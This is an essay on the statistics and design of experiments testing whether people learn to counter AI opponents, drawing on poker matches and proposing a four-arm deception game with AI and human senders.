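A recent poker tournament between language models was much better suited to measuring average results precisely than to showing how models adapt to an opponent over a long match. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had every pair of models play 20,000 hands, split into independent episodes of 100. A model could look back only at the current episode, so it never had more than 99 hands from which to learn about its opponent. The researchers revealed both players' cards after every hand to speed up this learning, but the tournament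 still can't show how a model would do after 1,000 hands against the same opponent.

### Enough data to rule out luck

Suppose an experimenter compares the AI's win rate in n early rounds with its win rate in n late rounds. If the AI wins each round with probability p and the rounds are independent, each win rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. This is largest when p is one-half, so 0.25/n is a safe value to plan with. The difference between the two win rates has twice that variance, and its standard error is

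√(0.5/n)

By the usual convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true change of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed change as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call 80% power, the true change δ has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving δ = 2.8√(0.5/n) for n gives

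n = 3.92/δ²

Detecting a 10-point change therefore takes about 390 rounds in each period, a 5-point change about 1,570, and a 2-point change 9,800.

Rounds by the same person are not independent, because some people are better players than others. If the early and late rounds come from different people, as in a staggered design, the experimenter should multiply n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

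where m is the number of rounds per person and ρ is the correlation between two rounds by the same person. Take an illustrative ρ of 0.04, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 points between people's true win rates. With 20 rounds per person, the design effect is 1.76, so a 10-point change requires about 690 rounds from 35 people in each group. With 100 rounds per person, it requires about 1,940 rounds from 20 people. Five times as much play per person doesn't even halve the number of people, since one person's rounds can never provide more information about the average player than 1/ρ rounds by different people, here 25.

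Liu and colleagues report that people taking the persuasion quiz complied with Claude 67.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20.2 percentage points between people. If everyone had been equally persuadable, chance over ten questions would have produced a standard deviation of only 14.8 points. Squaring the ratio of the two standard deviations gives a design effect of about 1.9, so the roughly 3,500 answers provided as much information as about 1,900 independent ones.

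Comparing the same people's early and late rounds cancels out stable differences in skill, but not differences in how much they learn. If everyone learned the same amount, 20 people playing 20 early and 20 late rounds each would be enough to detect a 10-point fall. If half of them improved by 20 points and the other half not at all, the experiment would need about 27 people.

The analysis has to use the same grouping. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated their margins of error with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random to see how much the result varies. They drew whole 100-hand episodes instead of single hands. In an experiment with people, the natural block is everything one person played.

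### Enough exposure for learning to level off

Even a perfectly precise average can be wrong about the AI's lasting advantage if it includes rounds in which people were still learning. On the exponential learning curve, where B is the AI's initial excess and τ the learning time, the excess after t rounds is B·exp(−t/τ). Averaging this over the first N rounds (and treating rounds as continuous) gives the amount by which the experiment overstates the asymptote:

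Bτ(1 − exp(−N/τ))/N

The following values are for an illustrative B of 20 points and τ of 30 rounds.

| Rounds per person | Overstatement in the average of all rounds | Excess remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.0 points | 14.3 points |
| 30 | 12.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 100 | 5.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 300 | 2.0 points | Less than 0.01 points |

The formula doesn't include the number of people. If 10,000 people played ten rounds each, the margin of error would be under half a point, but the estimate would still be 17 points too high.

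The overall average also approaches the lasting win rate much more slowly than the players adapt. After 100 rounds the AI has lost nearly all of its excess, but the average still overstates its lasting win rate by 5.8 points because it includes the early rounds. Once N is several times τ, the overstatement is roughly Bτ/N, so halving it takes twice as many rounds. Leaving the early rounds out of the estimate is far more efficient. With the same B and τ, the average of rounds 101 to 200 is only 0.2 points too high, compared with 3 points for the average of rounds 1 to 200.

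To decide where the late period should start, the experimenter can choose the largest acceptable excess, ε, and solve for the number of rounds it takes to reach it:

τ·ln(B/ε)

For an ε of 1 point, this gives 90 rounds if τ is 30 and 180 if τ is 60. Experimenters won't know τ beforehand, so they should plan for the slowest learning that seems plausible, perhaps based on a pilot study. If learning follows a power curve, even the longest practical experiment may be too short.

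### What 120,000 hands of poker could detect

Poker results are much noisier than those of a game in which each round is simply won or lost, because a few large pots can decide a session. Even Libratus's 120,000-hand match was too short to detect a change in the program's advantage unless the change was enormous.

Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002. If that p-value is two-sided, the margin is about 3.7 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 39.5. Brown and colleagues' paper on ReBeL gives 39 for the same match. If the match is split into two halves of 60,000 hands, and if hands are independent and luck varied equally in both halves, the difference between the two halves' average margins has four times the variance of the overall average. Its standard error is therefore about 79.

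The difference between Libratus's win rates in the two halves of the match would have to exceed about 155 thousandths of a big blind per hand to be significant at the 5% level, which is more than its whole margin of victory. Libratus could have won 220 thousandths per hand in the first half and 75 in the second, losing two-thirds of its lead, and the drop still would not have been significant. The true change would have to be about 220 thousandths for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a fall of 50 thousandths, about a third of the lead, with the same probability would have taken some 2.35 million hands, or more than a year of play at 6,000 hands a day.

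Individual players' results are even weaker evidence about learning. Brown and colleagues estimate a standard error of 78 thousandths of a big blind per hand for Dong Kim's share of the match, so his results would have had to change by more than 300 thousandths between halves for the change to be statistically detectable. They also note that luck makes it impossible to compare the four professionals statistically.

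### Duplicate deals

Experiments can reduce the effect of luck by having players play the same cards twice with the sides reversed. In the Claudico match, each professional had a partner in another room who received the cards that Claudico held against the first player. In Ganzfried's example, one human holds a pair of aces against the computer's kings and wins $5,000, while the partner holds the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. The first result alone suggests that the human played better, but the computer is $5,000 ahead once both sides have played the same cards.

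The method removes only part of the luck because two players with the same cards may play them differently, with one folding at once and the other staying in and losing everything on the last card. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) combined duplicate deals with another correction and narrowed its confidence intervals by roughly 20%, as much as playing about 50% more hands would have.

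In a study of learning, the two partners should have the same exposure to the AI, or the comparison can't separate the effects of experience and luck. Another option, proposed here, is to use the same decks to compare early with late play. Half the players get deck 1 early and deck 2 late, and the other half get them in the opposite order. An unusually favourable deck then affects both periods equally.

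### How AIVAT removes luck

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, removes much more variance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) designed it for games with hidden information in which the experimenter knows the strategy of at least one player, usually the AI.

The method starts with a value function, u, which estimates how many chips the AI can expect to win from each situation. Suppose the AI's position before the last card is worth 200 chips on average across all the cards that could come, and the card that does come makes it worth 900. AIVAT subtracts the 700 chips of good luck from the AI's result. It treats the AI's own random choices in the same way. If the AI bluffs 30% of the time in some situation and happens to do so in this hand, AIVAT subtracts the difference between the estimated value of bluffing and the average value of the AI's options, weighted by how often it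 chooses each. In simplified form, the adjusted score is

result + Σ [average u before the event − u after the event]

where the sum covers every card dealt and every choice the AI made.

Because the human can't see the AI's cards, they would have played the same way whichever cards the AI held, as long as its visible actions were the same. AIVAT can therefore also replace the single observed result with an average over all the hands the AI could have held, weighted by how likely the AI was to play each of them that way.

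These corrections don't favour either side. Since the probabilities of the cards and of the AI's choices are known, each correction averages zero over many hands, even if the value function is poor. A poor value function just removes less luck. In simulated no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a single hand from 26.0 chips to 8.1, so an experimenter could get the same precision from a tenth of the hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT worked even better in the DeepStack study. If it had worked as well for Libratus as in the simulations, a change between the halves of the match would have needed to be only about 50 thousandths, instead of 155, to be significant.

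But AIVAT's precision may decline as people learn. Burch and colleagues also tested it on Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker. When the opponent played as the value function assumed, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, it removed 75%. A person who has found an unusual counter-strategy also departs from the assumed play, so the adjusted scores may be noisier in late rounds than in early ones, though still correct on average. Experimenters should therefore estimate the standard error separately for each period.

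The experimenter also needs a record of the probability the AI gave each possible action at every decision. Brown and Sandholm's six-player poker program, Pluribus, lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 88. After adjustment with AIVAT, the loss became a win of 48 with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, reanalysed the same hands without access to Pluribus's probabilities, and an older method that corrects only for the cards left the standard error at 85.

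Kim and Sandholm mainly warn that researchers must fix the value function before they see the data. When they instead chose one to make the scores vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which can't happen in a game where one player's winnings are another's losses. They could also choose a value function that made every player appear to lose.

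Adjusting scores for luck doesn't make people learn faster, and it may tempt experimenters to run shorter matches. Kim's adjusted score over 7,500 hands against ReBeL had a standard error of 69, slightly lower than the 78 from his 30,000 hands against Libratus. But he had only a quarter as many hands in which to find a weakness.

### A rule for stopping

The experiment can stop when the AI's win rate has levelled off, but researchers often use the wrong test for this. They fit a line to the late rounds and conclude that learning is over if its slope does not differ significantly from zero. A small experiment will usually produce that result even if people are still learning. If 20 people play 100 late rounds each, the standard error of the slope is about 3.9 percentage points per 100 rounds. The test would then miss a real fall of 5 points per 100 rounds in the AI's win rate about three times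 out of four.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the slope is small. The experimenter sets a margin in advance and declares a plateau only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the slope lies inside it. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. With 20 people, the interval would be about 13 points wide, too wide to fit inside a margin of ±2 points, so the experiment would have to continue.

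The margin should depend on how much of the AI's excess could still be left. On an exponential curve,

remaining excess = τ × rate of decline

If the AI's win rate is falling by 2 points per 100 rounds and the learning time τ is 30 rounds, the AI has only 0.6 points left to lose. If τ is 500 rounds, the same slope means it has 10 points left to lose. A reasonable margin for the slope, proposed here, is the largest acceptable excess divided by the longest plausible learning time. Accepting 2 points of excess and allowing for a τ of up to 100 rounds gives a margin of 2 points per 100 rounds.

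If the AI's win rate really is flat and near 50%, an 80% chance of passing the test with this margin requires about 640 people playing 100 late rounds each, or 80 people playing 200. Doubling the number of late rounds cuts the number of people needed by a factor of eight, because the slope can be estimated much more precisely over a longer period and each person also contributes more rounds. These figures assume that everyone's slope is the same, so a real experiment would need more people.

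Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of the AI's lasting win rate. The experimenter should set a maximum width for the interval around that estimate as well, and a maximum length for the experiment in case it never meets both requirements.

### Looking at the results before the end

Repeating the test after every session and stopping at the first clear answer raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. If nothing is changing, someone who tests for a change at the 5% level after each of five equal sessions, using all the data so far, has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" change at least once. Repeated equivalence tests have a similar problem, because a temporary lull in learning may look like a plateau.

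If the experimenter will check the results only a few times, they can plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold. Testing at the 1% level on each of five occasions keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

An experimenter who wants to monitor results continuously can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence intervals that is valid at every sample size at once (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, 2018). An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen beforehand, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance that all its intervals contain it. The experimenter can therefore recalculate the interval as data arrive and use the results to decide when to stop, without raising the error rate (*Confidence Horizons*, 2026).

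The drawback is a wider interval. One standard version is at least about 55% wider than an ordinary 95% interval from the same data, so it needs about 2.4 times as many observations to reach the same width. The experiment may still end early if the result is clear.

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) extends the method to problems for which exact guarantees are usually unavailable, including some that use inverse-probability weighting. The extension would suit an experimenter who weights the remaining players to correct for dropout. It relies on large samples, so monitoring shouldn't start with the first few players.

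A confidence sequence for a single fixed quantity doesn't work if the late period keeps moving as the experiment goes on. One solution is to fix the number of rounds each person plays, calculate each person's slope over the same late rounds, and add the slopes to the sequence as people finish. The experimenter can then use the data to decide how many people to recruit, but not how long each person plays. If the experimenter wants the option of longer play, planned interim analyses with a stricter threshold are simpler.

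### Why a plateau can end

An experiment can pass the equivalence test just before people find a winning strategy. With two of Brockbank's rock-paper-scissors bots, this could have happened at round 200.

More data from the same period can only put an upper limit on how often people discover a weakness in the AI's play. Suppose 100 people play 300 rounds each and nobody finds one. If the chance of a discovery is the same in every round, that chance could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, since 30,000 rounds at that rate would produce no discovery about 5% of the time. At the same rate, 30 million rounds of public play would produce about 3,000 discoveries. The real risk could be higher still if people need to play more than 300 rounds before they can recognise the weakness.

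A flat average learning curve can also hide a trick that only a few players have found, so the experimenter should invite the most successful players back for a new series of rounds against the same frozen AI. If they keep winning, the AI has a weakness that other people may be able to learn to exploit.

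## A complete experiment, worked through

The experiment proposed here combines the preceding designs in one study of deception. Software tosses a fair coin and shows the result only to the sender, who writes the receiver a true or false message of up to 120 characters. The receiver guesses the result and then sees it. The receiver scores a point if the guess is right; otherwise the sender does. The rules follow a game in *When Less is More* (2025), a study of how deception evolves, in which the sender also gains only if the receiver guesses wrong.

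The outcome is the rate of successful deception, the share of all rounds in which the receiver guesses wrong. This includes rounds in which the receiver disbelieves a true message, because a sender may tell the truth expecting not to be believed. Either player can hold the rate at 50%, the sender by choosing messages at random and the receiver by guessing at random. A rate above 50% therefore means the sender is exploiting the receiver, and a rate below 50% means the sender is revealing information to the receiver.

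Human senders will probably start by deceiving the other player in slightly under 50% of rounds. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies in which people correctly judged 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. A sender who lied half the time would deceive such people in 46% of rounds.

Receivers may have plenty to learn about an AI sender. In *RogueAI* (2026), a public game in which people question AI agents to find out which one is lying, players detected the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only surface features of the replies detected it 75.6% of the time. Messages of 120 characters may contain fewer such clues, so a pilot should test whether the AI's messages contain any.

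### The four arms

The experimenter randomly assigns 480 receivers to four arms of 120 and tells them all that the sender may be a human or an AI. Each receiver plays five weekly sessions of 40 rounds.

| Arm | Sender in sessions 1–4 | Sender in session 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Frozen AI | The same frozen AI |
| B | A human | The frozen AI |
| C | An AI that the team updates after each session | Its latest version |
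| D | A human | The same human |

Each receiver in arms B and D keeps one human sender, just as each receiver in arm A keeps one AI. The main results come from session 5. A minus B estimates opponent-specific learning through staggered exposure, and it is negative if people have learned to resist the AI. C minus A estimates the effect of updating, and A minus D the AI's remaining advantage over humans. A fourth comparison, B minus D, gives the AI's lead over humans among people who know the game but not the AI. The comparisons fit together:

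A − D = (A − B) + (B − D)

If the deception rates are 53% in arm A, 59% in B and 47% in D, the AI starts with a 12-point advantage over humans (B minus D). Receivers reduce it by 6 points by learning about the AI (B minus A), and the other 6 points remain (A minus D).

Human senders gain practice too. By the start of session 5, those in arm D have played 160 rounds against the same receiver and may know that person's habits well, while the frozen AI starts every session with the same memory. A minus D can therefore shrink even if nobody learns anything about the AI.

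Something similar happened in the closest existing study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). About 2,000 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from the comparison group.

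The human senders from arm B are free in session 5, so the team can use them to measure the effect of practice. If they play 120 newly recruited receivers, the difference between their deception rate and the human senders' rate in session 1 shows roughly how much they have improved.

C minus A is limited in a different way, because all 120 receivers in arm C meet the same four updates. The comparison therefore measures only one run of the updating process, and other engineers might have made better or worse changes. Splitting the arm into four groups of 30, each with its own series of updates, would show how much the results vary between runs, but each update would then draw on fewer records.

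### How small a difference the experiment can detect

Each arm plays 4,800 rounds per session. With a correlation of 0.05 between two rounds by the same receiver, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, which leaves about 1,630 effective rounds. The standard error of a difference between two arms is 1.75 points, so the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.9 points. If the team tests each of the three main comparisons at the 1.7% level, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the difference it can detect with the same probability rises to 5.7 points.

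The correlation is a guess, and the evidence on its size is mixed. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people in Australia and Germany could judge whether speakers in recordings were lying. Someone who did well on some recordings was hardly more likely than anyone else to do well on the rest. The paper's reliability figures imply correlations of only 0.002 to 0.014, and at 0.014 the experiment described here could detect a difference of 3.6 points. But by session 5 some receivers may have found a clue that others have missed, which would raise the correlation. In the persuasion quiz with Claude, the spread of compliance implies a correlation of about 0.1, which would raise the detectable difference to 6.3 points.

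Human senders add another source of variation. In the German sample, the accuracy of listeners' judgments varied more across speakers (a standard deviation of 23 points) than across listeners (11 points). *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, an analysis of more than 45,000 such judgments, objects that earlier research did not separate speakers from their individual messages, so some of the apparent difference between speakers may come from which message each one happened to record. With 40 messages per sender in each session, the proposed experiment could separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message.

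Either way, the team should recruit many human senders. Suppose their true deception rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 120 senders in arm D, the detectable difference between A and D is 5.5 points before any correction for multiple tests. With 12 senders who each play ten receivers, the detectable difference is about 9.5 points, even though the number of rounds is the same.

A minus B will also understate what people learn, because receivers in arm B get to know the AI during session 5. If the learning time is 30 rounds, the average over 40 rounds retains only 55% of the AI's initial excess, so a 10-point novelty effect would appear as a 5.5-point difference. The first ten rounds retain 85%, or 8.5 points. Comparing only those rounds is noisier, with a detectable difference of 6.9 points, but it would still be more likely to reveal the effect. The team should plan to report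 both comparisons.

### Possible results and what they would mean

The deception rates below are illustrative. With the stricter 1.7% threshold, a difference has to exceed about 4 percentage points to be significant, or nearly 5 if it involves arm D.

| A | B | C | D | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 56% | 49% | 47% | Most of the AI's lead over humans was novelty. A lasting lead of a few points remains possible. |
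| 53% | 59% | 54% | 47% | Part of the lead was novelty, and part survived 160 rounds of exposure. |
| 56% | 57% | 56% | 47% | The lead survived. Either the AI has no weakness that people can use, or they haven't found it. |
| 62% | 56% | 61% | 47% | Exposure made people easier to deceive, perhaps because they came to trust the AI. |
| 48% | 56% | 55% | 47% | Updating restored the lead, by repairing a weakness or by making the AI unfamiliar again. |
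| 50% | 53% | 51% | 47% | The AI beats humans against people who are new to it. Whether the lead lasts is unclear. |
| 50% | 51% | 50% | 56% | Humans finished ahead. Earlier sessions may show whether they improved or led from the start. |

The row with 50%, 53%, 51% and 47% is the easiest to misread. B minus D is 6 points, which is significant, while A minus D is 3 points, which is not. These two results don't show that the lead disappeared with experience. The direct test of that is the difference between A and B, which is also only 3 points and not significant. The team would need more receivers to settle the question.

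Results from session 5 alone can't show the effect of general practice. Suppose the frozen AI deceived players in arm A in 57% of rounds in session 1 and 49% in session 5, and deceived players in arm B in 49% of rounds in session 5 too. The 8-point fall in arm A then has little to do with knowing this AI.

Receivers' beliefs about the sender could also affect A minus B. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the people who talked with GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, although the instructions mentioned only "an advisor". The researchers had slowed its replies to a human pace, but its messages were about four times as long as people's. The 120-character limit removes the length clue, but not differences in style. If receivers in arm A realise in the first week that they face an AI, and those in arm B only partway through session 5, some of the difference between the arms may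 come from that knowledge.

The team should therefore ask receivers what they thought the sender was, but only after the last round. Hackenburg and colleagues left the question out altogether to avoid influencing later conversations.

### What to fix before the first session

| Decision | Proposed choice |
|---|---|
| AI | A private copy of a model with published weights, with its prompt, settings and starting memory saved |
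| Updates in arm C | One a week, by a written procedure that uses only arm C's records |
| Absent human sender | The pair rebooks, and nobody changes arm |
| Pay | An hourly wage, a completion bonus, and money for each point in one of the last three sessions, chosen at random |
| Main tests | A − B, C − A and A − D in session 5, each at the 1.7% level |
| Exclusions | Attention checks before random assignment, and none afterwards |
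| Missing sessions | Weighting, with bounds for drop-out as a check |
| End of the experiment | After session 5, with no earlier look at the results |

Several of these choices come from problems in existing preregistered studies. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in their first experiment but had to use GPT-5 in the fourth, because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Kirk and colleagues avoided this risk by using Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are published, but it is much smaller than the leading models.

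Using live human partners can make it harder to keep the groups comparable. When Jones and colleagues could not find a participant a human adviser within three minutes, they moved that person to the AI group, and 47% of the AI group arrived this way. The AI's advantage held when these participants were excluded, but people who log on when few others are online may differ from the rest. Booking each pair for a fixed time avoids such transfers. All four arms should also recruit from one pool at the same time, unlike in Anwar and Georgalos's study, which ran its human-partner group at a second university because the first had run out of participants.

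A plan published in advance can still be flawed. Jones and colleagues had planned to compare a helpful AI's success in its first and last conversations, and they found no significant rise. The comparison turned out to be unfair, because advisers had argued for the truth in 80% of the first conversations but only half of the last ones, and truth was easier to defend. In a fairer comparison, which they had not planned, the AI's success rose from 74% to 90%. The team can catch such mistakes before recruiting anyone by running its whole analysis on simulated data with a known effect and checking whether the analysis recovers it.

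The number of people to recruit depends on how many will stay. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completed weeks, and 91% of those who started reached the final session. Fewer than a third of those who registered with Carrillo and colleagues completed every conversation, though some of the others may never have started. Starting with 140 receivers per arm would leave 120 if one in seven dropped out.

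Kirk and colleagues also ran a separate experiment in which 1,506 people had a single session with the AI at the start and a follow-up survey a month later. Comparison with this group can show how a month of use affects people's beliefs, but the group includes no newcomers in the final week, whereas arm B does. The same project included weekly attempts by the AI to change people's moral judgements and donations. Those results, which the researchers plan to report separately, may be the best available guide to how large an effect to expect in the proposed experiment.

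### A quarter of the budget

The full experiment requires 2,400 completed receiver sessions and 1,080 completed sender sessions. At a minute per round and £12 an hour, basic pay for these sessions is about £28,000. A team with a quarter of that budget can afford about 870 sessions.

It is better to keep only arms A and B, with 62 receivers each and all five sessions, than to shrink every arm to 30 receivers. With 62 receivers per arm, the team could detect a difference of 6.8 points in session 5, whereas with 30 it could detect only differences of about 10 points. Arms A and B also allow a comparison with human senders. Arm B is the same as arm D until the end of session 4, so the difference between A and B in session 4 estimates the AI's lead over human senders among receivers who began that session with 120 rounds of experience. Allowing for variation between senders, the team could detect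 a lead of nearly 8 points.

The team can't make any claim about updating. It also can't measure the AI's lead over humans in session 5, or separate the part of that lead that people removed from the part that remained. If A and B differ by only 3 or 4 points, the team can't tell whether people learned anything about the AI.

There are two other ways to save money, each with a drawback. Sessions of 20 rounds would pay for 124 receivers per arm and lower the detectable difference to 5.6 points, but receivers in arm A would enter session 5 with 80 rounds of experience instead of 160, and slow learners might not yet have found anything. Replacing arm B's human senders with a different AI would pay for 87 receivers per arm at the full session length, with a detectable difference of 5.8 points. The experiment could then no longer test whether the AI deceives people better than a human does, so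 this version suits only a team that wants to know whether people can learn to resist the AI.
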